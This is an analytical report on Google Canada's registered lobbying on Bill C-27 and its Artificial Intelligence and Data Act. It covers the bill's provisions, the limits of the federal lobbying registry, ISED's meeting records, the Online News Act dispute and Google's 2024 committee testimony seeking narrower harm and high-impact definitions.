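# Google Canada's registered lobbying on Bill C-27 and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

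## Bill C-27, its AI law and Canada's lobbying registry

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, was a Canadian federal bill that would have replaced the country's private-sector privacy law and created its first general law on artificial intelligence, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). Google Canada Corporation, Google's Canadian subsidiary, reported lobbying federal officials on the bill between 2022 and 2024. The bill was still in committee in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued, which ended the session and any government bills that had not passed.

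### The bill as tabled

François-Philippe Champagne, then the federal innovation minister, introduced C-27 in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022. His department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), had written it. The bill contained a new AI statute and, as CTV News reported in *Privacy bill sets out rules on use of personal data, artificial intelligence*, revived parts of a privacy bill from late 2020 that had not become law.

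*Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), the Library of Parliament's summary of the bill as tabled, describes three separate acts within it: the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), an act setting up a privacy tribunal, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA).

The CPPA would have replaced the main part of the 2000 Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act. It kept consent as the default basis for collecting, using or disclosing personal information, with exceptions. A company did not need consent for certain business activities, or where it had a "legitimate interest" that outweighed any adverse effect on the person. Both exceptions applied only if a reasonable person would expect the collection or use and its purpose was not to influence the individual's behaviour or decisions. Individuals could ask a company to delete their data, within limits,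 and to explain an automated system's prediction, recommendation or decision that might affect them significantly.

The bill changed enforcement more than it changed the rules. Under the old law, the Privacy Commissioner could issue only non-binding recommendations at the end of an investigation. Under the CPPA, the Commissioner could order a company to comply and could recommend a financial penalty to the new tribunal, which alone could impose one. The tribunal, with three to six members, would also hear appeals from the Commissioner's decisions. Once the Commissioner or the tribunal had found a violation, the people it affected could sue for damages.

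### What AIDA required

AIDA had 41 sections, compared with the CPPA's 130. It covered AI systems in international and interprovincial trade, but excluded federal government institutions and anything under the control of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's intelligence and signals agencies.

Much of AIDA depended on its definition of "harm". *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) reproduces the definition, which covers "physical or psychological harm to an individual", damage to an individual's property, and economic loss to an individual. Each type concerns a single person, so damage to an election or to a community as a whole would not obviously count. A witness whose parliamentary testimony appears on openparliament.ca, a site that republishes the debates, said the definition was so "siloed and individualized" that it left the legislation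 toothless. AIDA's second category, "biased output", covered discrimination, though also case by case. It meant output that treats a person adversely and without justification on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits.

The bill required anyone who designed an AI system, developed it or made it available for use to first assess whether it was a "high-impact system". If it was, that person had to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output, then monitor whether those measures were followed and whether they worked. Anyone who made the system available or ran it had to publish a plain-language description of its uses, outputs and mitigation measures. If use of the system caused "material harm", or was likely to, the person responsible had to notify the minister as soon as feasible. The bill also imposed record-keeping duties throughout,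 and a separate duty on companies that used anonymized data.

The bill's central category was high-impact systems, but it left the criteria for them to regulations that the government would write after Parliament had passed the act. A company therefore could not tell from the bill whether any given product was covered. Regulations would also define "material harm" and set the qualifications of auditors, the form of the records and the entire scheme of administrative fines, including their amounts. The act's statement of purpose referred to "serious harm", which the act did not define. Cabinet would have made most of these regulations and the minister the rest. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* presented AIDA as a first step towards a new regulatory system.

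The minister's powers, by contrast, were in the text. The minister could:

- demand a company's records;
- order an audit at the company's expense, on reasonable grounds to believe it had broken the rules, and then order it to act on the findings;
- order a company to stop using or offering a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm;
- order a company to publish information about its compliance, though not its confidential business information.

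An order filed in the Federal Court would have the force of a court order. The minister could also designate a senior official as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner and delegate any of these powers to that official, except the power to make regulations. The witness who criticized the definition of harm also objected to this arrangement, because a commissioner with only the powers the minister chose to delegate could not enforce the act independently.

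### Penalties

Both acts tied their maximum fines to worldwide revenue. The figures below, from Charland and colleagues, are the maximums for companies. In each case, the higher amount applies.

| Breach | Maximum on indictment | Maximum on summary conviction |
|---|---|---|
| AIDA: failing in the duties above, or obstructing or misleading the minister or an auditor | $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue | $5 million or 2% |
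| AIDA: general offences | $25 million or 5% | $20 million or 4% |
| CPPA: offences such as hiding a data breach or defying the Commissioner's order | $25 million or 5% | $20 million or 4% |

Separately from any prosecution, the privacy tribunal could impose a CPPA penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue. The highest fine under the old privacy law was $100,000.

AIDA's 5% tier covered three offences more serious than poor compliance. The first was possessing personal information to build or use an AI system while knowing or believing that the information came from a crime, including an act abroad that would be a crime in Canada. The second was making a system available while knowing that it was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial property damage, or being reckless about that risk, if the harm or damage then occurred. The third required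 intent to defraud the public and to cause substantial economic loss to an individual. Individuals convicted of any of these faced up to five years less a day in prison. A company that only neglected its risk assessments fell in the 3% tier and had a defence if it could show due diligence.

### Google's stake in the bill

Google makes most of its money from advertising, and it uses machine learning to rank search results, recommend videos and choose which advertisements people see. It also develops AI models and sells access to them. AIDA covered designing AI systems, developing them and making them available, and Google did all three. Whether search ranking or video recommendation would count as high-impact depended on criteria that nobody had yet published.

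The CPPA was more directly relevant to the advertising business. Its consent exceptions did not cover data that a company collects to influence people's behaviour or decisions, a purpose that seems to include targeted advertising. The right to an explanation covered "recommendations" as well as decisions, at least when they could significantly affect a person.

A fine of 5% of revenue exceeds $25 million once a company's revenue passes $500 million, and a fine of 3% exceeds $10 million once revenue passes about $333 million. The dollar amounts were therefore irrelevant for a company as large as Google. But the text tied the penalty to the revenue of the "person" sentenced, so the size of the fine might have depended a good deal on whether a court convicted the Canadian subsidiary or its American parent.

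### From tabling to law

A government bill starts with first reading, when the minister tables it. At second reading, MPs debate its principle and vote on whether to send it to a committee. The committee hears witnesses, receives written briefs, and then votes on each clause and any amendments. The full House considers the committee's version and votes at third reading. The Senate repeats the process, and Royal Assent makes the bill law.

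C-27 completed second reading on 24 April 2023, ten months after it was tabled, and went to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (the industry committee). It got no further, and openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022) still lists it as in committee as of that date. Even Royal Assent would not have put AIDA into effect, because cabinet was to set the start dates for its provisions later.

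A company that wanted to change AIDA could approach ISED and the minister's office, which could propose amendments, or the MPs who would vote on them. It could also wait and try to influence the regulations. Canadian law treats most of this as lobbying and requires some of it to be made public.

### What the Lobbying Act makes public

The preamble to the Government of Canada's *Lobbying Act* (1988) calls lobbying "a legitimate activity" and says that the public should be able to know who engages in it. The act applies to people who are paid to communicate with federal public office holders about certain subjects, including developing legislative proposals, passing, defeating or amending bills, and making regulations. The term "public office holder" covers almost everyone who works for the federal government or Parliament.

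There are two kinds of lobbyist. Consultant lobbyists work for clients and must file a separate registration for each client within 10 days of agreeing to the work. In-house lobbyists are employees who lobby for their employer, and the company's most senior paid officer files a single registration for them within two months of the day the duty to register arises.

That duty arises only when lobbying makes up a "significant part" of one employee's duties, or would if one employee did all the lobbying. The Commissioner of Lobbying, the independent officer who runs the registry, long interpreted this as 20% of one person's time over a month, counting preparation and travel. In a news release, the Commissioner of Lobbying (2025) put the old threshold at 32 hours a month and announced a new one of 8 hours in any four weeks. The change took effect in January 2026, so the old, higher threshold applied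 the entire time C-27 was before Parliament.

Under section 7 of Canada's *Lobbying Act*, a company's registration is a standing entry that must list the employees who lobby, any public offices they used to hold, the subjects and bills they discuss or expect to discuss, the institutions they contact or expect to contact, and the techniques they use, such as meetings, letters or appeals to the public. Because a registration includes expected contacts, a department's name in it does not prove that the company contacted that department.

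Communication reports record actual contacts. A company files them by the 15th of the month after the contact. Each one gives the date, the subject matter, and the official's name, title and institution. The reports cover only contacts with designated public office holders, a narrower group made up of ministers and their staff, MPs, senators, deputy and assistant deputy ministers, and some other senior posts, so a meeting with a policy analyst at ISED would not normally be reported.

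The Government of Canada's *Lobbyists Registration Regulations* (2008) further limit which contacts a company must report. A contact about legislation must be reported only if it was oral, arranged in advance, and initiated by someone other than a public office holder. If a Google employee emails an assistant deputy minister new wording for AIDA's high-impact clause, the email is lobbying and the time spent on it counts towards the registration threshold, but Google does not have to file a communication report. It does have to file one if the employee books a call to discuss the same wording, but not if the assistant deputy minister books the call.

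Section 4 of the act exempts oral and written submissions to parliamentary committees in proceedings that are a matter of public record, simple requests for information, and discussions with an official about how that official applies an existing law to the company. Testimony and briefs to the industry committee on C-27 are therefore in Parliament's records, not the registry. Letters and emails to officials do count as lobbying, but a registration shows only that a company writes to the government, not when, to whom or how often.

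*The “Dirty Dozen” Secret Lobbying Loopholes in Canada’s Federal Lobbying Law* (2026), by Democracy Watch, a campaign group that wants stricter rules, advises readers to discount any claim to list all the lobbying on an issue. The text of the Lobbying Act and its regulations supports that advice. The entries that do exist deserve more trust, because whoever files a return must certify that it is true to the best of their knowledge, and the Commissioner can ask the official named in a report to confirm it. But neither the return nor the report has to state what the company asked for, so a company that wants a bill defeated can file the same words as one that wants it passed unchanged.

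## What Google's registry filings show

Google's filings name Bill C-27. Lobbied Canada's *Google Canada* page, which republishes registry data, reproduces a 2026 entry on the Digital Charter Implementation Act, "more specifically the creation of" the CPPA, the privacy tribunal act and AIDA. The entry covers all three parts of the bill but doesn't state Google's position on them. It refers to C-27 as a former bill, so this wording dates from after the bill died in January 2025, and Google may have used different wording while the bill was before Parliament.

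Bill C-27 was one of many subjects in Google Canada's lobbying filings. Reevely (2022), in *The Room Where It Happens*, a lobbying column in the Canadian business publication The Logic, counted 25 subjects on which the company could lobby in July 2022, a month after the minister tabled the bill. They included digital skills in the public service, immigration and particular provisions of the Income Tax Act. The 2026 entries also include open banking, copyright, the North American trade agreement and several bills on online content.

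Besides the C-27 entry, the 2026 list includes entries on the possible regulation of AI, the government's own use of AI, public investment in computing power, and a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI. A conversation about rules for chatbots could fit three of those descriptions.

### Who did the lobbying

Sabrina Geremia, Google Canada's managing director, headed the in-house registration. The Registry of Lobbyists' *Elections in Active Registrations on* (2024) shows it was active on 20 December 2024, along with registrations for two outside consultants, Katlyn Harrison and Josie Sabatino of the lobbying firm Summa Strategies. The list includes only registrations that name elections as a subject, so Google may have had other consultants at the time.

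Consultants' entries seem to have been narrower than Google's own. The ones on Lobbied Canada that refer to Google as "the client" cover arranging meetings about privacy, the digital economy and broadcasting, and one version adds artificial intelligence. They list Bill C-11, on streaming services, and most versions also list Bill C-18, on payments for news, but none lists C-27.

*Exploring the Influence of Big Tech Lobbying on Canadian Tech Policy* (Black, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the in-house lobbyists on Google's registration as of July 2025 had worked for the Canadian government. It highlights a former first secretary of Canada to the United States and a former chief of staff in the Opposition Whip's office. Former designated public office holders may not lobby for five years after leaving office, but the ban does not cover most mid-level staff. Black and colleagues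 worry that former government employees bring contacts and inside knowledge of procedure to Google. The worry is reasonable, but the lobbyists' former jobs do not show what they did about C-27.

Google Cloud Canada Corporation, which sells cloud computing, is a separate company with its own filings. The Registry of Lobbyists' *Service Canada (ServCan) in Active Registrations on* (2024) lists a new registration for it, dated 1 May 2024, under Adam Yahn, another Summa consultant. A municipal filing, Toronto Lobbying Report's *Lobbying Report SM30198*, lists artificial intelligence among the company's services. AIDA could have affected the cloud business too, but counts for Google Canada Corporation leave out anything its cloud affiliate reported.

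### How much lobbying, and about what

Reevely found that Google Canada recorded 54 contacts between the start of May and late July 2022, compared with 14 in the same months of 2021. Microsoft and TikTok recorded nine each and Facebook six. The count covers every subject on which Google lobbied, so it does not show how much of the increase concerned C-27. That bill existed for less than half of the period. The streaming bill passed the House of Commons in June, and the news bill was also before Parliament.

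The annual totals also don't separate out Google's lobbying on C-27. The Tech Lobby project tracks seven large technology companies in the registry. Its *2024 Tech Lobby Annual Report* (2025) found about as much lobbying in 2024 as in 2023, with Amazon and Google doing the most. Lobbying of MPs rose 46%, and the companies turned more towards Conservatives. Those findings combine all seven companies and all subjects, including eight bills, one of which was C-27, so Google's own lobbying of MPs could have risen by much more than 46%, or fallen.

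Google kept lobbying after AIDA died. Lobbied Canada counted 152 communications by the company in the year to summer 2026, a total that covers all subjects.

The Registry of Lobbyists' *Recent Monthly Communication Reports* contains at least nine Google Canada reports for September 2024. Five of the contacts were with political staff, one each in the Prime Minister's Office and the offices of the innovation, justice, health and heritage ministers. Three were with MPs and one was with a senator. None of the reports names a career public servant, although such reports normally omit officials below the senior ranks.

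### One report, field by field

The contact most likely to have concerned AIDA was the one with the innovation minister's office. The registry's listing gives these details:

| Field | Entry | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Registrant | Google Canada Corporation, in-house | Google reported the contact itself, not through a consultant |
| Official | Matthew O'Connell, policy adviser, Office of the Minister, ISED | The contact reached the office responsible for C-27 |
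| Communication date | 11 September 2024 | The bill was in committee |
| Posted date | 15 October 2024 | Google filed on the last permitted day |
| Subject matter | Justice and Law Enforcement, Science and Technology | Two general categories, with no bill and no request |
| Number | 16607-617809, amended from 16607-617782 | Google had corrected an earlier version |

The full report also names the company's most senior paid officer. The registry includes that name on every in-house report, so Geremia's name on a report is not evidence that she took part.

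The two codes don't establish that Google discussed AIDA with O'Connell, although O'Connell's job and the state of the bill make that a natural guess. Google used the same pair for an adviser to the justice minister on 16 September, an MP on 24 September and an adviser in the Prime Minister's Office the next day. Eight of the nine reports include both codes. Two of the eight also list health, and Google's registered subjects include a bill on health information technology.

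In their study of the Online Harms Act, Bill C-63, Black and colleagues treat the same codes as a sign of lobbying on online content and suggest that Google was trying to shield its platforms from content rules. The codes are no better evidence of that than of lobbying on AIDA. Google could have raised both bills with O'Connell, or neither; his meeting a week later with the Digital Research Alliance of Canada was reported under only one code, "Science and Technology".

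The difficulty is worse for a company of Google's size because, as Reevely pointed out, the more varied a company's interests are, the harder it is to tell what any one contact was about. He contrasted Google with a consultant for the telecom company Globalive, whose meetings were easy to interpret because he had registered on a single subject, the purchase of wireless licences and related assets. The Tech Lobby also reported that technology companies were moving to more generic subject labels in 2024, which made lobbying on C-27 harder to follow.

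### The department's own list of meetings

The government produced a better record of who discussed C-27. On 9 November 2023, the industry committee passed a motion asking for details of the minister's consultations. Champagne replied with a list from his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. It covered 314 meetings on C-27 and related privacy and AI issues that his office and the department had held since the bill was tabled. Google appears six times, and DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, appears twice.

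| Date | Company | Government participants |
|---|---|---|
| 17 August 2022 | DeepMind | Surdas Mohit, department |
| 1 September 2022 | Google Canada | Ian Foucher, minister's office |
| 1 November 2022 | Google | Surdas Mohit, department |
| 25 January 2023 | DeepMind | Mark Schaan, Samir Chhabra and Surdas Mohit, department |
| 21 February 2023 | Google | Jaxson Khan, minister's office |
| 17 April 2023 | Google | Jaxson Khan, minister's office |
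| 13 September 2023 | Google and five other companies, roundtable on the AI code of conduct | Mark Schaan, department |
| 22 September 2023 | Google | Jaxson Khan, minister's office |

Google had six of the 314 meetings, a modest share. Microsoft had at least 16 and Amazon nine, counting the same roundtable. Teresa Scassa, a University of Ottawa professor, had seven. In the summer 2022 registry count, by contrast, Google had six times as many contacts as Microsoft. This difference suggests that much of Google's lobbying that summer was about other things. Some meetings matter more than others, but the list doesn't show how long they lasted or what anyone said.

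The registry should contain reports for some of these meetings but not all. Google had to report its four meetings with Foucher and Khan, who were ministerial staff, unless the minister's office had requested them. The roundtable probably needed no report, since ISED appears to have convened it. Whether Google had to report the November 2022 meeting depends on Mohit's rank, which is not on the list. DeepMind is a different company from Google Canada, and two meetings in five months would have left it well below the old registration threshold. A meeting that appears on ISED's list but not in the registry is therefore not by itself evidence that Google broke the rules.

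ISED's list is also incomplete, since it leaves out Google's separate meetings with MPs, senators, the Prime Minister's Office and other departments. The registry is the main public source for those meetings.

In February 2024 Google told the industry committee that, to its knowledge, the government had not consulted it before tabling C-27. ISED's list of meetings begins after tabling, so it cannot confirm or refute that answer. The meetings listed are consistent with it, since the first with DeepMind came nine weeks after the bill and the first with Google Canada eleven weeks after. In his covering letter, Champagne also wrote that the government consulted on AIDA after introducing it. Reevely's count shows that Google was in touch with federal officials in the spring of 2022, but that does not mean it saw a draft of the bill.

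### The fight over the Online News Act

During C-27's first year, Bill C-18 was more urgent for Google. C-18, which became the Online News Act in June 2023, required large platforms to pay news organizations for carrying their content. The heritage minister, Pablo Rodriguez, was responsible for C-18, but many of the same Google lobbyists worked on both bills and relied on the same access to the Prime Minister's Office and MPs.

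Google's campaign included meetings and tests that blocked news sites in Canada. A House of Commons committee demanded the company's internal communications about the tests and a list of the blocked sites. In an exchange on openparliament.ca, a questioner complained that Google had sent only documents already available on its website.

Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's American parent, appeared before the committee on 20 April 2023. He proposed replacing the bill with a fund that Google would contribute to and an independent board would run (House of Commons, 2023). Chris Bittle, a Liberal MP, had searched the registry for Walker and another Google executive, Richard Gingras, and asked whether either had registered. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Walker agreed that both had been in Ottawa in recent months but did not believe they had registered. At another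 hearing, Geremia said she knew that the two men had come to lobby parliamentarians on C-18.

That was not necessarily a breach, because a short visit by an executive of the parent company could fall below the registration threshold. But it means the most senior people to lobby for Google in Canada could do so without being named in the registry.

Bittle also accused Google of astroturfing, which means paying for support that looks independent. In a question recorded on openparliament.ca, he said that at least one Canadian group had taken money from a Google subsidiary, and he cited a report that Google funded 36 of the European organizations that had lobbied on EU technology laws. Walker replied, "We are neither astroturfing nor hiding", and added that Google was following Canada's lobbying rules. Michael Geist, a law professor who testified in a related study, gave Walker some support on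 a related point. He had looked through the work of the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog that tracks Google's funding of academics, and found virtually no Canadian examples. However, his search covered research papers rather than the advocacy groups in Bittle's accusation.

The registry shows the last stage of Google's campaign on the news bill fairly well. *The Room Where It Happens* (Reevely, 2023) found that Google contacted Rodriguez's staff repeatedly in early June 2023 and also reached several aides to the prime minister. Google contacted Rodriguez himself on 22 June, the day the bill became law. News Media Canada, the publishers' association on the other side, reported 28 contacts from May to July and in a couple of cases gave the subject as "government procurement", which shows how loosely filers can use the subject codes. ISED's list has no Google meeting between 17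 April and 13 September 2023. Google's June contacts were almost certainly about the news bill, not AIDA.

Despite this activity, the bill passed without major amendments. Google then said it would remove links to Canadian news, as Meta was already doing on Facebook and Instagram. On 29 November 2023, Google agreed to contribute C$100 million a year, according to *Google Reaches $100M Agreement with Canada*, a summary by the law firm Goodmans. In June 2024, Google notified the broadcasting regulator that the Online News Act applied to Google Search (Krishnamurti, 2024, *Registration as a “Digital News Intermediary” pursuant to the Online News Act*).

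Whether Google won is debatable. It had opposed the act and ended up paying under it, but Black and colleagues describe the C$100 million as a cap, and a known annual cost is better for the company than the open-ended one it had faced. The threat to drop news probably did more to secure those terms than the June meetings did. Penrose reports in *Inside Big Tech’s playbook to halt media compensation laws* that Google and Meta made similar threats in Brazil, Indonesia and Australia. Communication reports don't record such threats, so a count of meetings is a poor measure of a company's bargaining power.

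### Criticism of the registry and proposals to change it

Black and colleagues argue that the registry only appears transparent. They say many records list little more than the company, the department and a category. They also object that the Commissioner of Lobbying has never formally charged a technology company, although the absence of charges could reflect lawful conduct under lenient rules as much as weak enforcement. They recommend more detailed reporting, stronger enforcement and coordination between departments to monitor complex campaigns.

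Parliament considered the Lobbying Act in 2026. In committee evidence published by the Government of Canada, the registrar of a different lobbying regime, which has had major amendments in force since 2020, described three features that support transparency there. The first is "registration by default", which removes much of the argument over how many hours a lobbyist has worked. The second is a monthly report for any lobbying communication with a senior public office holder, a broader duty than the federal one. The third is the power of the registrar's office to impose administrative penalties in significant cases.

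The same registrar urged the committee to keep the law simple, and that is the best argument for leaving the federal reports short. Every new field takes filers time and gives the Commissioner's staff more to check. The Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada (2025), which has funding for up to 36 full-time employees, offered to help update the regulations and listed easier filing, less complexity and greater transparency as aims. The present rules also achieve part of what Parliament intended. By mid-October 2024, anyone could see that Google had spoken to the Prime Minister's Office and four ministers' offices the month before.

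Registration by default would have made little difference to Google Canada, which had already registered, though it might have covered DeepMind or a visiting executive like Walker. Monthly reports with a wider scope could have revealed emails to senior officials about AIDA's wording. Neither change would show what Google discussed with O'Connell on 11 September 2024. The monthly report would have to name the bill, as the registration already does.

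## What Google told Parliament it wanted

Google made its public case on 7 February 2024, when it appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology with Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The official transcript, *Evidence, Number 109* (2024), lists three Google witnesses. Jeanette Patell, Google Canada's director of government affairs, did most of the talking, and Will DeVries, a privacy lawyer, answered some questions. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on responsible AI, did not speak because the committee could not hear her over the video link.

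By then the minister had proposed amendments listing seven classes of high-impact use, including hiring, health care and policing. The companies were responding to those amendments as much as to the original bill.

Patell said that Google supported regulating AI and that amendments could make AIDA workable, but she offered no wording. She promised a written brief "shortly" and agreed to share specific amendments with the committee. Searches in English and French found no Google brief on C-27, although the House of Commons website has one from Google Canada on the Online News Act and one from Google (2026) on a bill about police access to data. Google may never have sent the C-27 brief, or the committee may not have published it. The testimony is therefore the best public evidence of what Google requested.

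### A threshold for harm

Patell's most specific request was to change the definition of "harm", which covered psychological harm and economic loss but set no minimum. She said the definition had "no calibration" and asked for a test of material harm, which would determine which risks a company had to identify and mitigate. She noted that other parts of the bill already referred to significant or material harm, so the problem might only be inconsistent wording.

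As tabled, AIDA required companies to assess and mitigate the risk of any harm from a high-impact system, but to notify the minister only of material harm. The difference could have been deliberate, so that companies would look for small problems but report only large ones. Google's proposal to limit the first duty to material harm would probably have reduced the work of compliance by narrowing what companies had to look for. The size of the reduction would have depended on the meaning of "material", which the bill left to regulations.

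Three weeks later the Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for something similar. It wanted "high-impact" to cover only uses with a material or legal impact, or similarly significant harm, in areas such as housing, employment, credit and health care.

### Factors for "high impact"

Google also wanted the definition of a high-impact system to include factors for regulators to weigh. Patell suggested the nature, severity and probability of harm, and the scale of use. The minister's list classified systems by area of use, so a trivial tool could fall into the same class as a consequential one.

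Google wanted low-risk systems left out of the high-impact category, while Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED, 2023) was prepared to keep them in and require little of them. In its guide to the amendments, ISED had already written that duties would scale with risk and that a low-risk use within a class would need only minimal mitigation. It also proposed severity and extent as criteria, but for adding or removing entire classes.

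Amazon's witness, Nicole Foster, gave the example of a job interview held over video software that detects the applicant's face and may blur the background. The minister's employment class covered AI used "in matters relating to determinations in respect of employment", including recruitment and hiring. An ordinary video-calling program might not have been covered, because classification depended on a system's intended use and blurring a background doesn't help decide whether to hire someone. A product sold specifically for job interviews is harder to classify. If it were covered, its maker would have had to meet all of AIDA's duties for high-impact systems. Foster said that some risk assessments cost millions of dollars, though ISED's promise of minimal effort suggests that this one would have cost far less.

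Google's test would almost certainly have excluded the blurring software from the law. If the blur fails, an applicant might be embarrassed that the interviewer saw an untidy bedroom, but would hardly suffer material psychological or economic harm. The law would still have covered software that scores applicants' recorded answers, since a wrong score can keep someone from getting a job.

A harder case is blurring software that hides part of an applicant's face more often if they have darker skin. Each affected applicant has a slightly worse interview, but none can show that they lost the job because of it. A material-harm test might exempt this software, but AIDA's separate rules on biased output could still apply. Google's threshold would have left those rules intact if it changed only the definition of harm. If it also determined which systems were high-impact, the duty to mitigate bias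 would not have applied to software below the threshold, because that duty covered only high-impact systems. Patell asked for both a harm threshold and new factors for "high impact", and without the wording it is impossible to tell which result Google intended.

She also said in her opening statement that a regulatory framework should weigh the benefits lost by not developing or deploying AI. She did not explain how, but a regulator that had to count those benefits would tend to impose lighter rules.

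### Sector regulators and international standards

Patell suggested that Canada follow the example of the United Kingdom, which relies on existing regulators to oversee AI in their own sectors. Foster's examples were Health Canada for medical uses and the federal banking regulator for financial ones. These bodies already know the risks and the companies involved. According to Hemmadi (2024), in *Tech giants to Ottawa*, ISED held that Canada needed a new law to fill gaps in existing rules and to help the public trust the technology.

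The gaps matter particularly for Google. A banking regulator can examine a bank's lending model, but it is less clear which regulator would examine search rankings. In the version Patell proposed for Google, AIDA would still contain the harm test and the factors for "high impact", and sector regulators would apply them.

Google also wanted companies to be able to show compliance through widely accepted tools such as international standards. A company that sells one system in many countries could then reuse much of its assessment instead of producing a separate one for Canada. Rick Perkins, a Conservative MP, asked how Canada could align with other countries' laws when those countries had not passed any. Foster replied that the act could refer to technical standards as they developed, and that standards bodies would probably publish several within months. Relying on standards would help Canadian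 exporters as well as Google. It would also give standards bodies more influence over the rules, and Amazon told the committee that it took part in their work.

### Penalties

Brad Vis, another Conservative, asked whether any other AI law carried a fine of up to 5% of global revenue. Patell knew of none and added that "the test is also a likelihood to contravene", which went beyond what Google usually saw.

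It is unclear which words in the bill she meant. AIDA's offence of knowingly or recklessly releasing a dangerous system included likelihood, but it also required the harm to occur, so a court could not have convicted a company under it for a likelihood alone. Removing likelihood could have made the offence much harder to prove, since prosecutors might have had to show that a company knew harm would follow.

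None of the other companies knew of a comparable fine either. But Article 99 of the EU's AI Act, whose main terms negotiators had settled two months earlier, allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches. Those fines are administrative, so the companies had a stronger case against AIDA's criminal penalties.

### Privacy requests

On the CPPA, Patell supported modernizing the law and asked for targeted changes. She agreed with the Chamber of Commerce that the consent provisions needed clarifying and should focus on "more consequential activities". The effect would likely have been fewer requests for consent. Google did not say whether it considered targeted advertising consequential, although that was probably the most valuable point in the privacy act for the company. In its testimony, on openparliament.ca, the Chamber called for clearer definitions and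 for harmonizing the bill with provincial and international standards.

Google also asked for a consistent federal definition of "minors" and clearer protection of their rights and freedoms. The age of majority is 18 in some provinces and 19 in others, so a single definition would let a company build one set of account rules for the whole country. Vis asked how Google would define sensitive information about children. DeVries gave no definition but distinguished younger children, whose parents are closely involved, from teenagers, who have more independence. He wanted a framework, like those in other countries, that let companies design products for users of different ages.

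The minister was already considering changes concerning minors. In an October 2023 note, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner said it would not oppose making a minor's information a factor under section 12 of the CPPA, but it wanted the list of factors to stay open-ended.

### Google's silence on content ranking

One of the minister's seven classes covered AI that moderates or prioritizes content on online platforms, including search engines and social media services. This class seems to cover Google Search and YouTube's recommendations. Geist (2023) called the proposal a surprise and wrote that it would make Canada an outlier compared with the European Union and the United States.

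Google took no position on it at the hearing. Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, argued against it and gave YouTube recommendations as an example of what it would cover. She called it content regulation "through the back door" and said such questions belonged in the government's planned online harms bill. Patell said only that Google shared "some of the concerns" others had raised with the committee.

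Google may have addressed the class in its brief or in private, or it may have been content to let Meta argue the point. One of Google's general requests, a material-harm threshold, could have exempted much of its ranking, because ranking one search result above another rarely does material harm to any one person. Scale of use, which Google also proposed as a factor, would have weighed against an exemption, because few systems reach as many Canadians as Google Search.

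Patell also did not discuss the duties that the amendments placed on general-purpose systems, which the other three companies criticized. Hemmadi reported that Google launched Gemini, its generative AI tool, in Canada the day after the hearing.

### How the four companies differed

All four companies wanted rules that distinguished more sharply between high and low risk. They disagreed about how much of the bill to keep.

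| Issue | Google | Amazon | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general AI law | Keep, with sector regulators applying it | Start with sector regulators and fill gaps later | Keep, without several of the amendments | Keep, with a narrower scope |
| Test for high impact | Material harm, plus factors such as severity | Meaningful decisions affecting rights, health or safety | Material harm, plus listed uses | Effects on life opportunities, safety or rights |
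| Content ranking | No position | No position | Remove from the list | No position |
| General-purpose systems | No position | Separate high-risk from low-risk uses | Leave most duties to later regulations | Match duties to risk |
| Enforcement | Objected to the "likelihood" test | Clarify criminal provisions | Remove audit and remote-access powers | Rethink criminal penalties |

Amazon was the most doubtful about the whole project. Foster called regulating AI across every sector in one law "a bit of a fool's errand", though she accepted that Canada would need some backstop legislation. She also asked whether the policing class, which covered AI that helps officers exercise their powers, included autocorrect on a traffic ticket.

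Microsoft's witness, Amanda Craig, complained that AIDA treated software for planning delivery routes like software for approving mortgages. Hemmadi pointed out that logistics was not among the listed high-impact categories. Craig had a stronger objection to the general-purpose rules, which she said were broad enough to cover low-risk tools. She cited a comparison by the law firm Osler that found 11 places where AIDA went further than the EU's act.

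Meta preferred the bill as tabled. Curran said the original was "quite good and quite workable" because it left the details to regulations, which could follow international agreements as they emerged. Google asked for more clarity in the legislation itself. Unlike Google's testimony, Meta's written brief, *Canada Bill C-27 (AIDA)* (2024), goes through the text clause by clause, deleting the content-ranking class and exempting open-source models from the act. The brief also welcomes greater certainty about which uses are high-impact, so Meta did not prefer the original bill in every respect.

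### The MPs' challenges

Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois attacked the companies' position most directly. He said they had told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that they supported regulation, but they found C-27 inadequate and kept pointing to other laws that Parliament could amend. He listed seven areas of law that had come up, including the Criminal Code and the Copyright Act, and said that changing them all would take endless work. He asked whether this was a clever way of saying that they wanted no regulation.

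Foster denied the charge and said that existing laws and regulators could act faster than a new regime. Garon doubted that Health Canada or the Chief Electoral Officer had the expertise. When he asked each company for a written list of the statutes it would change, Foster called that "a significant undertaking". Patell did not answer either question. Garon's charge fits Amazon better than Google, which asked for changes within AIDA. But most of those changes would have narrowed the act or lightened its requirements.

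Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party saw the choice as between trusting the government to write good regulations and trusting the companies without them. He listed penalties that each company had paid abroad. He raised a US lawsuit with Google over tracking people who thought they were browsing privately, and said it had led to a $5 billion fine. The $5 billion was the amount the plaintiffs had sought, and Google had settled the case. DeVries said he was not aware that the settlement applied outside the United States, but that Google had changed its explanation of private browsing for users everywhere. He attributed the difference in compensation to the American approach to private lawsuits. That answer arguably helped Masse's case for the bill, since the CPPA would have given Canadians their own right to sue.

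Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal, asked whether Parliament needed to act quickly, as Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, had urged the committee to do earlier that week. Curran said yes, and Craig agreed but wanted more consultation with other industries. Patell politely declined to endorse speed, citing a proverb about going fast alone or far together and saying that Canada should work with international partners.

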